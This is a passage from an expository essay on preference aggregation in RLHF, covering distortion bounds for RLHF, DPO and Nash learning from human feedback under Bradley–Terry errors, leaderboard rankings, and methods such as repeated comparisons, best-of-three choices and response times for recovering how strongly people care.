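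This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the utility difference grows. A difference of 0.223 moves someone's choice probability 5.6 percentage points away from 50%. A difference of 10 is 45 times as large but moves the probability only 50 points, or nine times as far. Each member of the minority therefore counts for as much as nine members of the majority, despite having 45 times as much at stake. More generally, Halpern and colleagues state that unless the choice probability is a linear function of the utility difference, two populations can have the same win rates and different average utilities. If the function were linear, every unit of utility would move the win rate by the same amount, so the win rate would reveal the average difference.

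### Straight lines around the curve

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much welfare can be lost through this flattening. They extended distortion, the worst-case welfare ratio, to people who choose with errors. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. The developer draws people at random from the population and draws both answers in each comparison independently from one distribution. People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, each with their own utilities but all with the same β. The number of people is unlimited.

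This restriction is weaker than requiring everyone's utilities to add up to 1, because it lets some people have far more at stake than others. But β now depends on the largest stake in the population as well as on how careful people are. When someone compares an answer worth 1 to them with an answer worth 0, the odds that they choose correctly are e^β to 1. In the second population above, a difference of 10 becomes a difference of 1 on the new scale, so β becomes 10.

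The proofs bound the logistic curve with two straight lines. The first is the tangent at the point where the two utilities are equal, where the curve is steepest, and its slope is s = β/4. The second joins that point to the point on the curve where the utility difference is 1. Its slope is flatter, f = σ(β) − ½, where σ is the logistic function. If a person prefers x to y by some amount, their chance of picking x exceeds one half by between f and s times that amount. If they prefer y, the chance of picking x falls below one half by between f and s times the amount.

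To get an upper bound on the win rate, we can count every gain from x at the steep slope and every loss at the flat one. Since utilities are never negative, averaging over the population gives

win rate of x against y − ½ ≤ s × ū(x) − f × ū(y)

where ū is average utility. Swapping x and y gives a matching lower bound. If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left side is zero or more, so ū(y) can be at most s/f times ū(x). This ratio is

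s/f = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

A majority vote between two answers can therefore lose at most a factor of s/f. If people chose without error, the loss would have no limit even with the same range of utilities, because 51% of people might be almost indifferent while the other 49% care a great deal. Bradley–Terry errors rule that out because people who are almost indifferent split almost evenly and can't produce a large majority.

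### A loss that no method can avoid

Gölz and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee less than s/f if each person makes only one comparison. If β = 4.6, people pick an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 in 1% of cases. Suppose 2.3% of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. The other 97.7% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. A's average utility is 0.0229, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others, so A is 2.34 times as good.

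The shares are chosen so that A wins exactly half of its comparisons with every other answer. Nobody distinguishes between the other answers, so they also split evenly among themselves. The developer sees a 50% win rate for every pair, and would see the same data if any other answer were in A's place. With 100 answers, every method must give at least one of them a probability of 1% or less. If that answer is the one in A's place, the method loses a factor of about 2.31, which approaches 2.34 as the number of answers grows.

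In earlier work from 2023, Yuanhao Wang and colleagues showed that comparisons don't determine the best policy when the developer doesn't know the law behind people's errors. The obstacle in the example above is different, because the developer knows the law and the value of β and still can't find the best answer.

If each person makes several comparisons, a sophisticated method could look for people who consistently choose A. But the bound still applies to any method that gives a Condorcet loser, an answer that loses every majority comparison, no more than an equal share of the probability. Raising the majority's utilities slightly above 0.01 makes A a Condorcet loser, although it's still the best answer on average. Most voting theorists consider this limit on Condorcet losers desirable, and RLHF and NLHF both meet it, so the bound applies to both.

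### The bounds for RLHF

Without a KL limit, RLHF puts all the probability on the answer with the highest Borda score. DPO has the same bounds, because it ranks answers the same way. For error-free rankings Borda's distortion is unlimited, but Gölz and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry errors limit it to (s/f)². Write W for the Borda winner, B for the answer with the highest average utility, and ū(D) for the average utility of a randomly sampled answer. The proof uses the straight lines twice:

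1. Borda scores average one half over the sampled answers, so W's score is at least one half. The upper line gives 0 ≤ s × ū(W) − f × ū(D), so ū(D) is at most s/f times ū(W).
2. B's Borda score exceeds one half by at least f × ū(B) − s × ū(D), from the lower line.
3. W's score is at least as high as B's, so s × ū(W) − f × ū(D) is at least f × ū(B) − s × ū(D).
4. Rearranging gives f × ū(B) ≤ s × ū(W) + (s − f) × ū(D). Replacing ū(D) with its limit from step 1 gives ū(B) ≤ (s/f)² × ū(W).

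They also give a lower bound for Borda, which is always above s/f and approaches β as β grows. Nobody has yet closed the gap between the two bounds. The following values come from their formulas:

| β | Errors at the largest stake | Least any method can guarantee | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

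The third column assumes one comparison per person and a large number of answers. All of these numbers grow with β, because people who choose more consistently reveal less about the strength of their preferences. Unlike the bounds for unit-sum utilities, they don't grow with the number of answers.

An example with β = 4.6 shows how Borda can do worse than the unavoidable loss:

| Share of people | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
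|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.8% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.9% | 0 | 0 | just over 0.01 |
| Average utility | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.010 |

A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other, and C narrowly beats B. If almost every sampled answer is B, comparisons with B determine the Borda scores, so C comes first. A is about 3.1 times as good as C and would beat it 50.8% to 49.2%, but the developer compares the two so rarely that this hardly affects the scores.

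### Majority cycles and maximal lotteries

A method could use each pair's win rate directly instead of turning all the win rates into one set of scores. But majorities can contradict one another even if every person is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a cycle that no fixed scores could fit. Whichever answer the developer picks, two thirds of people prefer another one.

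A maximal lottery deals with such a majority cycle by choosing an answer at random. The margin of answer x over answer y is the share of people who prefer x minus the share who prefer y. A lottery is maximal if an answer drawn from it has an average margin of zero or more over an answer drawn from any other lottery. In the symmetric example, the maximal lottery gives each answer a probability of one third.

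When the margins in a cycle differ, the maximal lottery gives the answers different probabilities. Suppose A beats B with 60% of the vote, B beats C with 70%, and C beats A with 65%. The margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The maximal lottery gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which is 44% for A, 33% for B and 22% for C. Against a rival that always gives A, the lottery's B answers lose by 0.2 on average and its C answers win by 0.3, so its average margin is −0.2 × 0.33 + 0.3 × 0.22 = 0. Its average margin is also zero against a rival that always gives B or one that always gives C.

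Finding a maximal lottery means solving a two-player game in which each player picks a lottery and receives its margin against the other player's lottery. The game treats both players alike, and one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann's 1928 theorem implies that such a game always has a strategy that at least breaks even. When one answer beats every other, the maximal lottery always picks it. Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984. According to Halpern and colleagues, other researchers later rediscovered them as the "game theory method" of voting and as the "von Neumann winner" in machine learning.

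### Training a model against itself

Rémi Munos and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2024. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), starts with a preference model that predicts the win rate for each pair of answers. It then trains the language model to produce answers that people prefer to those of a rival drawn from earlier or current versions of the same model. The training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Both sides have the same KL limit. Without that limit, the result for one prompt and a limited set of answers is the maximal lottery.

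The proof that NLHF achieves the best possible guarantee is short:

1. At the equilibrium, the NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every permitted rival. One of those rivals is the policy with the highest average utility.
2. By the upper straight line, the win rate against that rival exceeds one half by at most s × ū(NLHF) − f × ū(best).
3. This expression must therefore be zero or more, so ū(best) is at most s/f times ū(NLHF).

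This upper bound equals the lower bound for all methods that use one comparison per person, so no such method has a better worst case. With β = 4.6, s is 1.149 and f is 0.49, which gives 2.34. NLHF then achieves at least 43% of the best achievable average utility. Gölz and colleagues call this a reasonable guarantee, but it rests on an assumed error rate of 1%. If people made the worst possible choice only once in 10,000 times, β would be 9.2 and the guarantee would fall to 22%.

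The guarantee holds for any starting model and any KL limit, because the trained model is always compared with the best permitted policy. It also holds for other limits on how far the model can move from the starting model, as long as any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted. If the developer uses a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, the guarantee holds relative to every policy that is no further from the starting model than the trained model is.

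In the example where Borda picks C, NLHF without a KL limit would never pick C, because C loses to A. But NLHF can't recover preference intensities that the win rates don't contain, so in the 90/10 example it always gives answer 2, which is worse on average.

### How a KL limit can mislead RLHF

The limit on RLHF's loss applies only when it is free to choose the Borda winner. Under a KL limit, that answer may be out of reach, and the order of the remaining answers then matters. Gölz and colleagues use this to construct cases in which the loss grows exponentially with β. Here is one with β = 10:

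| Share of people | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99.955% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.10 | 0.00045 | nearly 1 |

C is by far the best answer, and RLHF gives it the highest score. A is 220 times as good as B and beats it in 73% of comparisons. But B beats C in 0.050% of comparisons, while A beats C in only 0.035%. The majority almost never pick either answer over C, so the few people who love B are enough to give it the higher win rate against C. If C comes up more than about 3,100 times as often as A or B, the comparisons with C outweigh those between A and B, and B gets a higher fitted score than A.

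Now suppose the starting model outputs A and B about half the time each and almost never outputs C. The KL limit lets the model move all its probability to either A or B, but doesn't let C become common. RLHF then moves almost all the probability to B, the worse of the two. NLHF has the same limit but uses the direct win rate, so it chooses A.

The growth is exponential because, as β increases, the majority mistakenly chooses against C exponentially less often, so an exponentially smaller minority can put B ahead of A. B's average utility shrinks with the minority, while A's falls only in proportion to 1/β. With β = 4.6 and a minority of 4%, the same construction gives a loss of about 5.

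The construction only works if the starting model is extremely unlikely to give C. With a KL limit of 1, keeping C's probability below 1% after training would require a starting probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Even a 1% chance of C would be too much in this example, because C is worth so much more than A or B. The construction combines feedback that is almost entirely about C with a starting model that practically never produces it. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on this mismatch and leave open what happens without it.

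### When neighbours meet only neighbours

RLHF can do even worse if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each comparison independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion then has no upper bound for any β.

Suppose everyone values answer X at 1, and there is a long sequence of other answers, Y₀, Y₁, Y₂ and so on. Three groups of equal size value the answers in this sequence in a repeating cycle of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, with the first group starting at 0, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.2. At each step, two groups gain 0.1 and the third loses 0.2, so the average utility stays at 0.1. But with β = 4.6, each answer beats the one before it with 50.4% of the vote, because the flattening curve gives the larger loss too little weight.

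Suppose the developer compares X only with Y₀ and every other answer only with its neighbours. The fitted score rises by about 0.015 at each step. X scores about 4.07 above Y₀, so the sequence overtakes X after about 280 steps. RLHF then ranks an answer with average utility 0.1 above one with average utility 1. Smaller utilities and a longer sequence can make the ratio between these averages arbitrarily large. Adding a very small number of comparisons between other pairs barely changes the scores.

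Independent sampling prevents this, because the developer would also compare X with the later answers, which X beats easily. With unlimited data, NLHF also avoids it, because it uses the true win rate of every pair, however rarely the developer samples that pair.

### The 2026 reply

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable verdict on RLHF than the original paper. One of its four authors, Nika Haghtalab, also worked on the original. The new paper studies RLHF with reward clipping, which limits scores to a fixed range, and traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the sampled answers and the starting model's answers. The analysis covers several ranges of KL penalty strength.

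In one range described as representative, RLHF's distortion grows in proportion to β × B, apart from logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the starting model. If B is 2, for example, the ratio is at most e², or about 7.4. When answers have the same distribution in the comparison data as under the starting model, the distortion grows only in proportion to β. This matches the growth rate of the best possible guarantee, although the constant may be larger.

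The two papers are consistent. In the construction with A, B and C, the starting probability of C is so small that the magnitude of its logarithm grows exponentially with β. B must then be at least about 2e^β, which is 44,000 when β = 10, so a bound proportional to β × B also allows an exponential loss. The papers differ in which mismatch they consider. In their lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko and colleagues describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and conclude that differences between users don't usually make RLHF break down.

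A developer can partly control this mismatch. The two distributions start out equal if the compared answers come from the same model that RLHF then trains. They can differ greatly if the developer reuses comparisons of another model's answers or selects unusual answers to compare. The favourable result therefore supports collecting comparisons of answers from the model being trained, as well as the training method.

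NLHF still has the better guarantee for large β. Even when the distributions match, Gölz and colleagues' lower bound for ordinary RLHF approaches β, about twice NLHF's worst case. A factor of two is a much weaker reason to change training methods than an exponential loss, especially since either method may do better on a particular dataset.

### Worst cases and ordinary data

Guarantees compare methods by their worst cases, which differ from method to method. In the 90/10 example with two additional bad answers, Borda correctly picks answer 1, but a maximal lottery picks answer 2 because it beats every other answer. In Shirali and colleagues' example with two equal groups, answer 2 has the highest average utility and beats both alternatives, so the maximal lottery correctly picks it, but Borda picks answer 1. The theorems don't show which of these situations is more common.

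The ratio also still depends on where the utility scale starts. In the original 90/10 example, adding 10 to everyone's utilities gave a ratio of 1.06, and dividing them by 11 to fit the range from 0 to 1 doesn't change it. If we instead set each person's worse answer to 0 and divide by 10.5, the averages are 0.10 and 0.043, and the ratio is 2.33. In both cases, choosing answer 2 loses the same 0.6 of average utility on the original scale. NLHF's guarantee allows a ratio of up to 5.5 in the first case and 5.25 in the second, so it holds in both even though NLHF picks the wrong answer.

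Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time and assume that the model can learn any mixture of answers to it. In practice, a preference model has to use comparisons from other prompts to predict win rates for answers nobody has compared, and the theorems don't cover its errors. Even for a fixed set of answers, the number of comparisons that NLHF's guarantee requires can grow with the inverse square of the probability of sampling the rarest answer. With 1,000 equally common answers, that factor is a million. NLHF is therefore independent of the sampling distribution only when data is unlimited. With limited data, the developer may have very few comparisons of the pairs that matter most.

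Researchers can't tell which method loses least on ordinary data without an estimate of how utilities vary between people, which anonymous comparisons can't provide. But the bounds let a developer rule out some large losses without knowing anyone's utilities, if people make errors in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes. The straight lines no longer apply if people with strong preferences make errors as often as people with weak ones.

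### Ranking models instead of answers

The same arithmetic applies to public rankings of AI models. On the website Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed language models and pick the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by their scores. Each combination of a user and a prompt counts as one person in the theory, and a language model's average utility is how useful it is on average for a random user with a random task.

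Suppose model A is better than model B by 10 on the 10% of tasks that are difficult, and B is better by 0.3 on the remaining 90%, perhaps because its style is more pleasant. A is more useful by 0.73 on average, but with β = 1, B wins 51.7% of the comparisons and ranks first, and more votes wouldn't change the ranking.

Gölz and colleagues apply their bounds for Borda to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. If the site drew pairs independently and β were 4.6, the most useful model could, in the worst case, be between 3.15 and 5.50 times as useful as the top-ranked one. But Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the upper limit doesn't hold and the gap could in theory be any size. Gölz and colleagues don't claim to have found such a gap in the site's data. They leave open whether its sampling distorts the ranking and whether maximal lotteries or the Copeland rule would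 do better.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues, proposes using maximal lotteries to evaluate AI models. A leaderboard based on them would give each model a probability instead of a score. If one model beat every other, it would get 100%. If the leading models formed a cycle like the uneven one above, they would share the top place with probabilities of 44%, 33% and 22%, which would show that no single model is the majority's favourite. Models outside the lottery would all get zero, so a complete ranking would need another rule.

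This approach has two advantages over Bradley–Terry scores. With enough votes on every pair, showing some models more often wouldn't affect the result. Adding exact copies of a model wouldn't affect the other models' chances either, whereas it can change a Borda ranking. But Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change a maximal lottery, however similar it is to the original. For example, if a new version of the leading model beats the old one with 50.1% of the vote and also beats all the others, the new version gets all the probability and the old one drops from 100% to zero.

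If β were 4.6, a model drawn from the lottery would be at least 43% as useful on average as the best one. But in the example with difficult and easy tasks, the maximal lottery also puts the more pleasant model first, because it uses only the 51.7%. Fixing that ranking would require votes that show how much each task mattered to the user.

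## Which further questions would recover the missing information?

When each person compares two answers only once, a 50% win rate can mean that everyone is indifferent or that two halves of the population have opposite preferences of equal strength. The two answers have the same average utility in both cases, but other welfare functions may rank one higher. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities, is higher for the first answer because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

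Some information may be missing because annotators have to choose even when they have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement in comparison data reflects lasting differences between people, ties hidden by a forced choice, or both. An "about the same" button would help to distinguish people who are indifferent from people who disagree, but it wouldn't show how strongly those who disagree feel.

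### Asking the same person twice

A developer could ask each person to make the same comparison twice and store the two choices together. Let p be the chance that a particular person picks answer 2. Single comparisons give only the win rate, which is the average of p across the population. If a person's errors on the two occasions are independent, they pick answer 2 both times with probability p², so the share of people who do this gives the average of p². Subtracting the square of the win rate gives the variance of p, which is zero only if everyone has the same p.

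| Population (choice sensitivity 1) | Answer 2 wins | Same person picks answer 2 twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 25% |
| Two halves, each preferring its answer by 1 | 50% | 30% |
| Two halves, each preferring its answer by 10 | 50% | 50% |

If the second choice came from a different random person, the last column would be 25% in every row. The missing information is in the correlation between one person's choices. Someone with a real preference tends to repeat it, while an indifferent person's first choice doesn't predict their second. With k linked choices per person, the developer learns the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ. Statisticians call these averages moments, and enough of them determine how p is distributed across the population.

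Utilities are harder to recover than choice probabilities. In the 90/10 example, 34.87% of people would pick answer 2 twice if it were worth −10 to the minority, and 34.88% would if it were worth −3. Repeating the question therefore shows that some people firmly reject answer 2, but it shows almost nothing about how much they lose from it.

### Two different questions

Different questions can measure intensity if they make people trade one quality of an answer against another. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) analyze this for linear utilities, where each person gives their own weights to an answer's d known features. They assume that everyone answers without errors and that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1. They also assume that the developer can ask about any direction in feature space, meaning any combination of feature differences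 between two answers.

In a simple example, people judge answers by accuracy and chattiness. For 60% of people, the weights on these features are 0.995 and 0.1, and for the other 40% they are 0.6 and −0.8. Answer 2 is one unit chattier than answer 1 and equally accurate. The majority gains 0.1 and the minority loses 0.8, so answer 2 wins 60% of comparisons but is worse by 0.26 on average. If answer 2 is also 0.15 units less accurate, the majority switches to answer 1, which shows that they value chattiness little compared with accuracy. The minority would accept the extra chattiness only if answer 2 were at least 1.33 units more accurate than answer 1.

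Ge and colleagues combine such evidence from questions in random directions:

average weights = (1/c) × average over questions of (share who prefer answer 2 × direction of the question)

Here the direction is the difference between the features of answers 2 and 1, scaled to length 1. The formula works because the directions in which a person prefers answer 2 fill exactly half of the space, centred on that person's weights. Averaging over all directions, with the rest counted as zero, gives the person's weights multiplied by a constant, c, which is the same for everyone. With two features, c is 1/π, or about 0.318. In the example, the average over questions is (0.266, −0.083), and dividing by c gives average weights of 0.837 and −0.26, so one more unit of chattiness causes an average loss of 0.26.

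So in this model, one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, without linking anyone's answers. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility results, which allow any utilities. The result depends heavily on the condition on the squared weights, which gives everyone the same overall stake, as unit-sum utilities do. That rules out a minority that cares ten times as much about everything.

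Even in this model, single comparisons can't reveal how much people disagree. Suppose half of the people want formal answers, the other half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. In a second population, people are split over length and nobody cares about formality. Any single question that varies both features produces a 50% win rate in either population. But a developer could ask each person two questions:

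1. Do you prefer an answer that is more formal and longer by the same amount?
2. Do you prefer an answer that is more formal and shorter by the same amount?

Each person in the first population answers yes to both questions or no to both, while each person in the second answers yes to one and no to the other. If the developer asks two linked questions in random directions, a similar formula gives the average product of any two weights. The developer can use these averages to calculate how much each answer's utility varies between people, and then maximise what Ge and colleagues call risk-adjusted welfare, which is the average utility minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

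Two linked comparisons per person determine the whole distribution of weights. Answering no to a comparison is the same as answering yes to its reverse, so single comparisons show only how many more people hold a given set of weights than hold the exact opposite. That is enough to determine the average of any quantity that changes sign when all the weights do. Every other moment is a sum of averages of products of two such quantities, and two linked answers determine the average of each product.

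Estimating all of this takes far more data than finding the average. The number of people needed to estimate the average weights, or the average products, to within an error of ε grows roughly as d/ε². For the fourth moments, the number required by Ge and colleagues' guarantee grows as d² with four linked comparisons per person and as (d + 1)¹⁴ with two. With ten features (d = 10), those factors are 100 and about 400 trillion. These are upper limits on what the method needs, but they suggest that asking each person a few more questions would help much more than recruiting many more people.

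A graded question can replace the second comparison. If people say only whether they strongly prefer answer 2, a "no" doesn't imply that they strongly prefer answer 1, so asking whether they strongly prefer answer 1 provides separate information. One such question per person is enough to determine the whole distribution for almost any threshold of "strongly". But the threshold has to be the same for everyone, and Ge and colleagues give no sample size for this version.

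### Choosing among three answers

Asking someone to choose the best of three answers also gives joint information about how that person compares them. Suppose half of the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each answer wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But if people were asked to pick the best of the three, an indifferent population would pick each answer a third of the time, while the divided population would never pick B.

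Keertana Chidambaram, Karthik Seetharaman and Vasilis Syrgkanis (2025) find in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that single comparisons can't identify how preferences vary between people who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, but that preferences over three answers can. They also adapt DPO to sort annotators into types while training a model for each type. Shirali and colleagues object that this adds considerable complexity, isn't guaranteed to work and needs further assumptions to identify the types.

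In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) instead assume that utilities follow a joint normal distribution across people. Each answer's utility has a mean and a variance, and each pair of answers has a correlation, which is positive if the same people tend to like both. If all the means are equal, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are, so pairwise choices can't reveal the correlations, but best-of-three choices can. Suppose answers A, B and C have equal means and variances, and C is uncorrelated with the other two. If A and B are also uncorrelated, C is the best of the three for 33% of people. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, they split the support of the people who like both, and C's share rises to 45%. If their correlation is −0.9, people who dislike one tend to like the other, and C's share falls to 26%.

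Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the best-of-three choices for all triples, with the win rates they imply, determine every mean and correlation, apart from the usual unknown unit and zero point. The data they require grows roughly with the square of the number of answers, and no method can avoid that growth. Their bound on the sample size also includes a factor of γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three answers. Since γ can't exceed 1/6, this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸, so the theorem establishes that estimation is possible but doesn't help decide how many annotators to hire.

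The normal distribution is also a strong assumption. As in distributional preference learning, the model gives the higher mean to whichever answer wins most comparisons, so it can't represent the 90/10 population. Its advantage is in choosing several answers together, or in predicting what one person will like from their other choices.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the second use on existing data from real people, including rankings of sushi and ratings of jokes and films. They gave each model a person's ranking of four items and had it predict which of two other items the person preferred. On the main sushi dataset, the normal model was right 68% of the time when fitted to best-of-three choices and 65% when fitted to pairs. A logistic model that ignores correlations was right 66% of the time. For the most frequently rated Netflix films, the normal model reached 61% with best-of-three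 choices and 56% with pairs, and the logistic model reached 61%. Best-of-three data clearly improved the normal model, but the simpler logistic model did as well or nearly as well.

The models' results differed more for a sushi menu of two items. The logistic model selected two kinds of tuna. The normal model fitted to best-of-three choices replaced one with sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who are less keen on tuna, so more people found a favourite on the menu. The researchers acknowledge that counting favourites isn't the same as measuring welfare, because it ignores how much each person gains.

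### Correcting direct training

Shirali and colleagues start from DPO and ask how to change it so that it maximises average utility. Without information about annotators this is impossible, so they first assume that the data include pairs of comparisons by the same person. DPO treats the win rate as if everyone had the average utility difference, Δ. A better approximation adds a term for the variance of the difference between people, V:

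win rate ≈ σ(Δ) + ½ σ″(Δ) × V

Here σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function σ and measures how sharply the curve bends. To estimate V, the developer trains a second model to predict how often the same person makes both of two given choices. That model gives the variance of p, as in the table of repeated choices. The developer then divides this variance by the squared slope of the logistic curve at Δ to approximate the variance of utility differences.

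The correction works poorly when a few people have extreme preferences. In the 90/10 example, the true variance of the utility differences is 10.9, but the estimated variance is only about 0.6, because the flat end of the curve hides how strongly the minority feels. Answer 1 is better by 0.6, but ordinary DPO puts answer 2 ahead by 0.24, and corrected training that starts from equal scores would put it ahead by 0.28. The method is better suited to moderate differences spread over many answers. In a simulation with three types of user and 40 possible answers, DPO favoured compromise answers, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average utility. Shirali and colleagues' theory implies that the correction should be applied at its full calculated strength, but a stronger correction worked even better in the simulation.

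With much richer data, a developer can recover the average utility difference exactly. Suppose all types of people are equally common, choice sensitivity is 1, and every pair of answers goes to a panel with one person of each type. The developer keeps only the unanimous panels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each person's odds of choosing answer 2 are e raised to their utility difference. Multiplying these odds gives the odds that a unanimous panel chooses answer 2, so the logarithm of those odds is the sum of everyone's utility differences, and dividing it by the panel size gives the average.

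A panel for the 90/10 example would have nine members of the majority and one of the minority. The log odds are 9 × 0.5 − 10.5 = −6, and dividing by ten gives −0.6, the correct average difference. If answer 2 were worth −3 to the minority, the log odds would be 4.5 − 3.5 = 1, and answer 2 would correctly come out ahead. But only about one panel in 6,400 would be unanimous in the first case, and one in 1,800 in the second. The developer also has to know which group each person belongs to, because a panel of ten random people gives the same odds as ten independent draws from the population, which reveal only the 56% win rate.

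Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any direct training loss that leads to the best policy given unlimited data must ignore every panel that disagrees, which wastes data. The theorem covers losses that depend on the answers only through their probabilities under the trained model and the reference policy. A developer who wants to train directly on all the data has to accept an approximation such as the variance correction. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores, and use the average to relabel the comparisons for DPO. This uses the data efficiently and reaches the right answer if the developer can learn each type's utilities, but it requires training and storing several models.

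Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-panel method on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, with three simulated types of user who wanted long, short or medium-length texts. The trained reward model agreed with the true average utility on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6% with ordinary anonymous data. For direct training, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The simulation redrew the three users' choices for each pair until they agreed, so these gains don't account for the answers that had to be discarded.

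### Asking for a few numbers

A developer could also ask people directly how much an option is worth to them. Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, where everyone ranks the options and then gives a number for a few of them. They assume that utilities can't be negative but don't require them to add up to 1, so rankings alone can't guarantee a distortion much below 100 when there are 100 options.

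In their method, each person first states the value of their favourite option, v. The developer then looks for the point in the person's ranking where values fall below v/10. Since the options are already in order, each question can halve the remaining range, so seven questions are enough for 100 options. For each person, the developer counts the favourite as v, the other options above the cut-off as v/10, and the rest as zero. The developer then adds these values across people and picks the option with the highest total.

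These estimates are never too high. Above the cut-off they are too low by at most a factor of 10, and below it they miss at most v/10 per person. The winner's estimated total is at least 1/100 of the sum of everyone's v, because each v counts towards one of the 100 options. The two sources of error can therefore each add at most 10 times the winner's total, for a distortion of at most 20. More cut-offs reduce it further:

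| Numbers each person gives, at most | Guaranteed distortion with 100 options |
|---|---|
| 8 | 20 |
| 15 | 9.3 |
| 22 | 6.3 |

*Every Bit Helps* (Soroush Ebadian and Nisarg Shah, 2025) shows that similar growth rates in distortion are possible with far fewer questions. For m options, distortion grows as √m with two numbers per person and as the cube root of m with three. No method with the same number of questions can improve on these rates.

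With only two options, one number from each person is enough. Suppose everyone in the 90/10 example reports how much better their favourite is than the other answer. The minority report 10.5, which adds 0.1 × 10.5 = 1.05 in favour of answer 1, and the majority report 0.5, which adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in favour of answer 2. Answer 1 is ahead by 0.6, which is the correct difference. But this works only if people know these numbers, report them honestly and use the same unit. Ge and colleagues think people find it hard to report numerical utilities, so they prefer to ask whether a preference is strong or weak.

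### What the extra information costs

There is little evidence that these methods would work with real annotators. Ge and colleagues' paper is theoretical, Shirali and colleagues simulated the users in their training experiments, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues derived three-way choices from existing human ratings and rankings. Real people reading three long answers may get tired and choose less carefully than the modeled annotators.

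The easiest improvement is to keep rankings whole. Developers who collect rankings of several answers already have linked judgements, but Halpern and colleagues note that they often split the rankings into separate pairs before training. Using the whole rankings would require no new data, although they can show only how the annotators who made them differ. If developers need new data, asking each person for a second comparison roughly doubles the reading, so a fixed budget covers about half as many people. Asking for the best of three answers instead adds only one more answer to read.

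How much privacy people lose depends on how much data the developer has to link. A best-of-three choice is a single record and needs no identifier. Two linked comparisons need only a shared random number, which the developer can discard after training. Panels with one person of each type are more intrusive, because the developer must know each person's type, which may depend on their politics, religion or health. A separate reward model for each type requires the same knowledge.

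The linear model is the most serious limitation of the two-question method. The developer has to produce pairs of answers that differ in any chosen combination of features, which may be impossible for real text, and Ge and colleagues leave open what can be learned from people's choices when only some questions are available. A third linked comparison would allow a partial check, because the distribution estimated from two comparisons predicts how often people will make each combination of three choices. But no number of error-free comparisons can test the assumption that everyone has the same overall stake, since such choices don't depend on the scale of a person's utilities.

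## Can the time people take to choose show how much they care?

Asking annotators more questions takes up their time, but recording how long they spend on each answer takes almost no extra effort. That time may show how strongly they feel, because people usually decide faster when one option is much better for them. Psychologists have found a similar pattern even when people say which of two numbers is larger, with faster answers when the numbers are further apart. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) also cites evidence from outside the laboratory, such as journal editors who take longer over borderline papers.

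### Evidence that builds up to a decision

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed the standard account of this pattern, the drift-diffusion model, in 1978. In the model, a person comparing two answers gathers evidence, starting from zero. The evidence drifts at a rate v, which depends on the utility difference, plus random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time. The person picks answer 2 if the evidence reaches a threshold at +a, and answer 1 if it reaches −a. Strong preferences make the drift faster, so the evidence reaches the threshold for the preferred answer quickly. Cautious people have a larger a, so they take longer and make fewer mistakes.

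Count a choice of answer 2 as +1 and a choice of answer 1 as −1. The evidence at the moment of decision is then a times this number. Since the noise averages out to zero, the average evidence at that moment also equals the drift times the mean time. Therefore

mean signed choice / mean time = v / a

The chance P of picking answer 2 needs one more step. The average of e^(−2v × evidence) stays at its starting value of 1, because the drift lowers it exactly as fast as the noise raises it. At the moment of decision this means that

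P × e^(−2av) + (1 − P) × e^(2av) = 1

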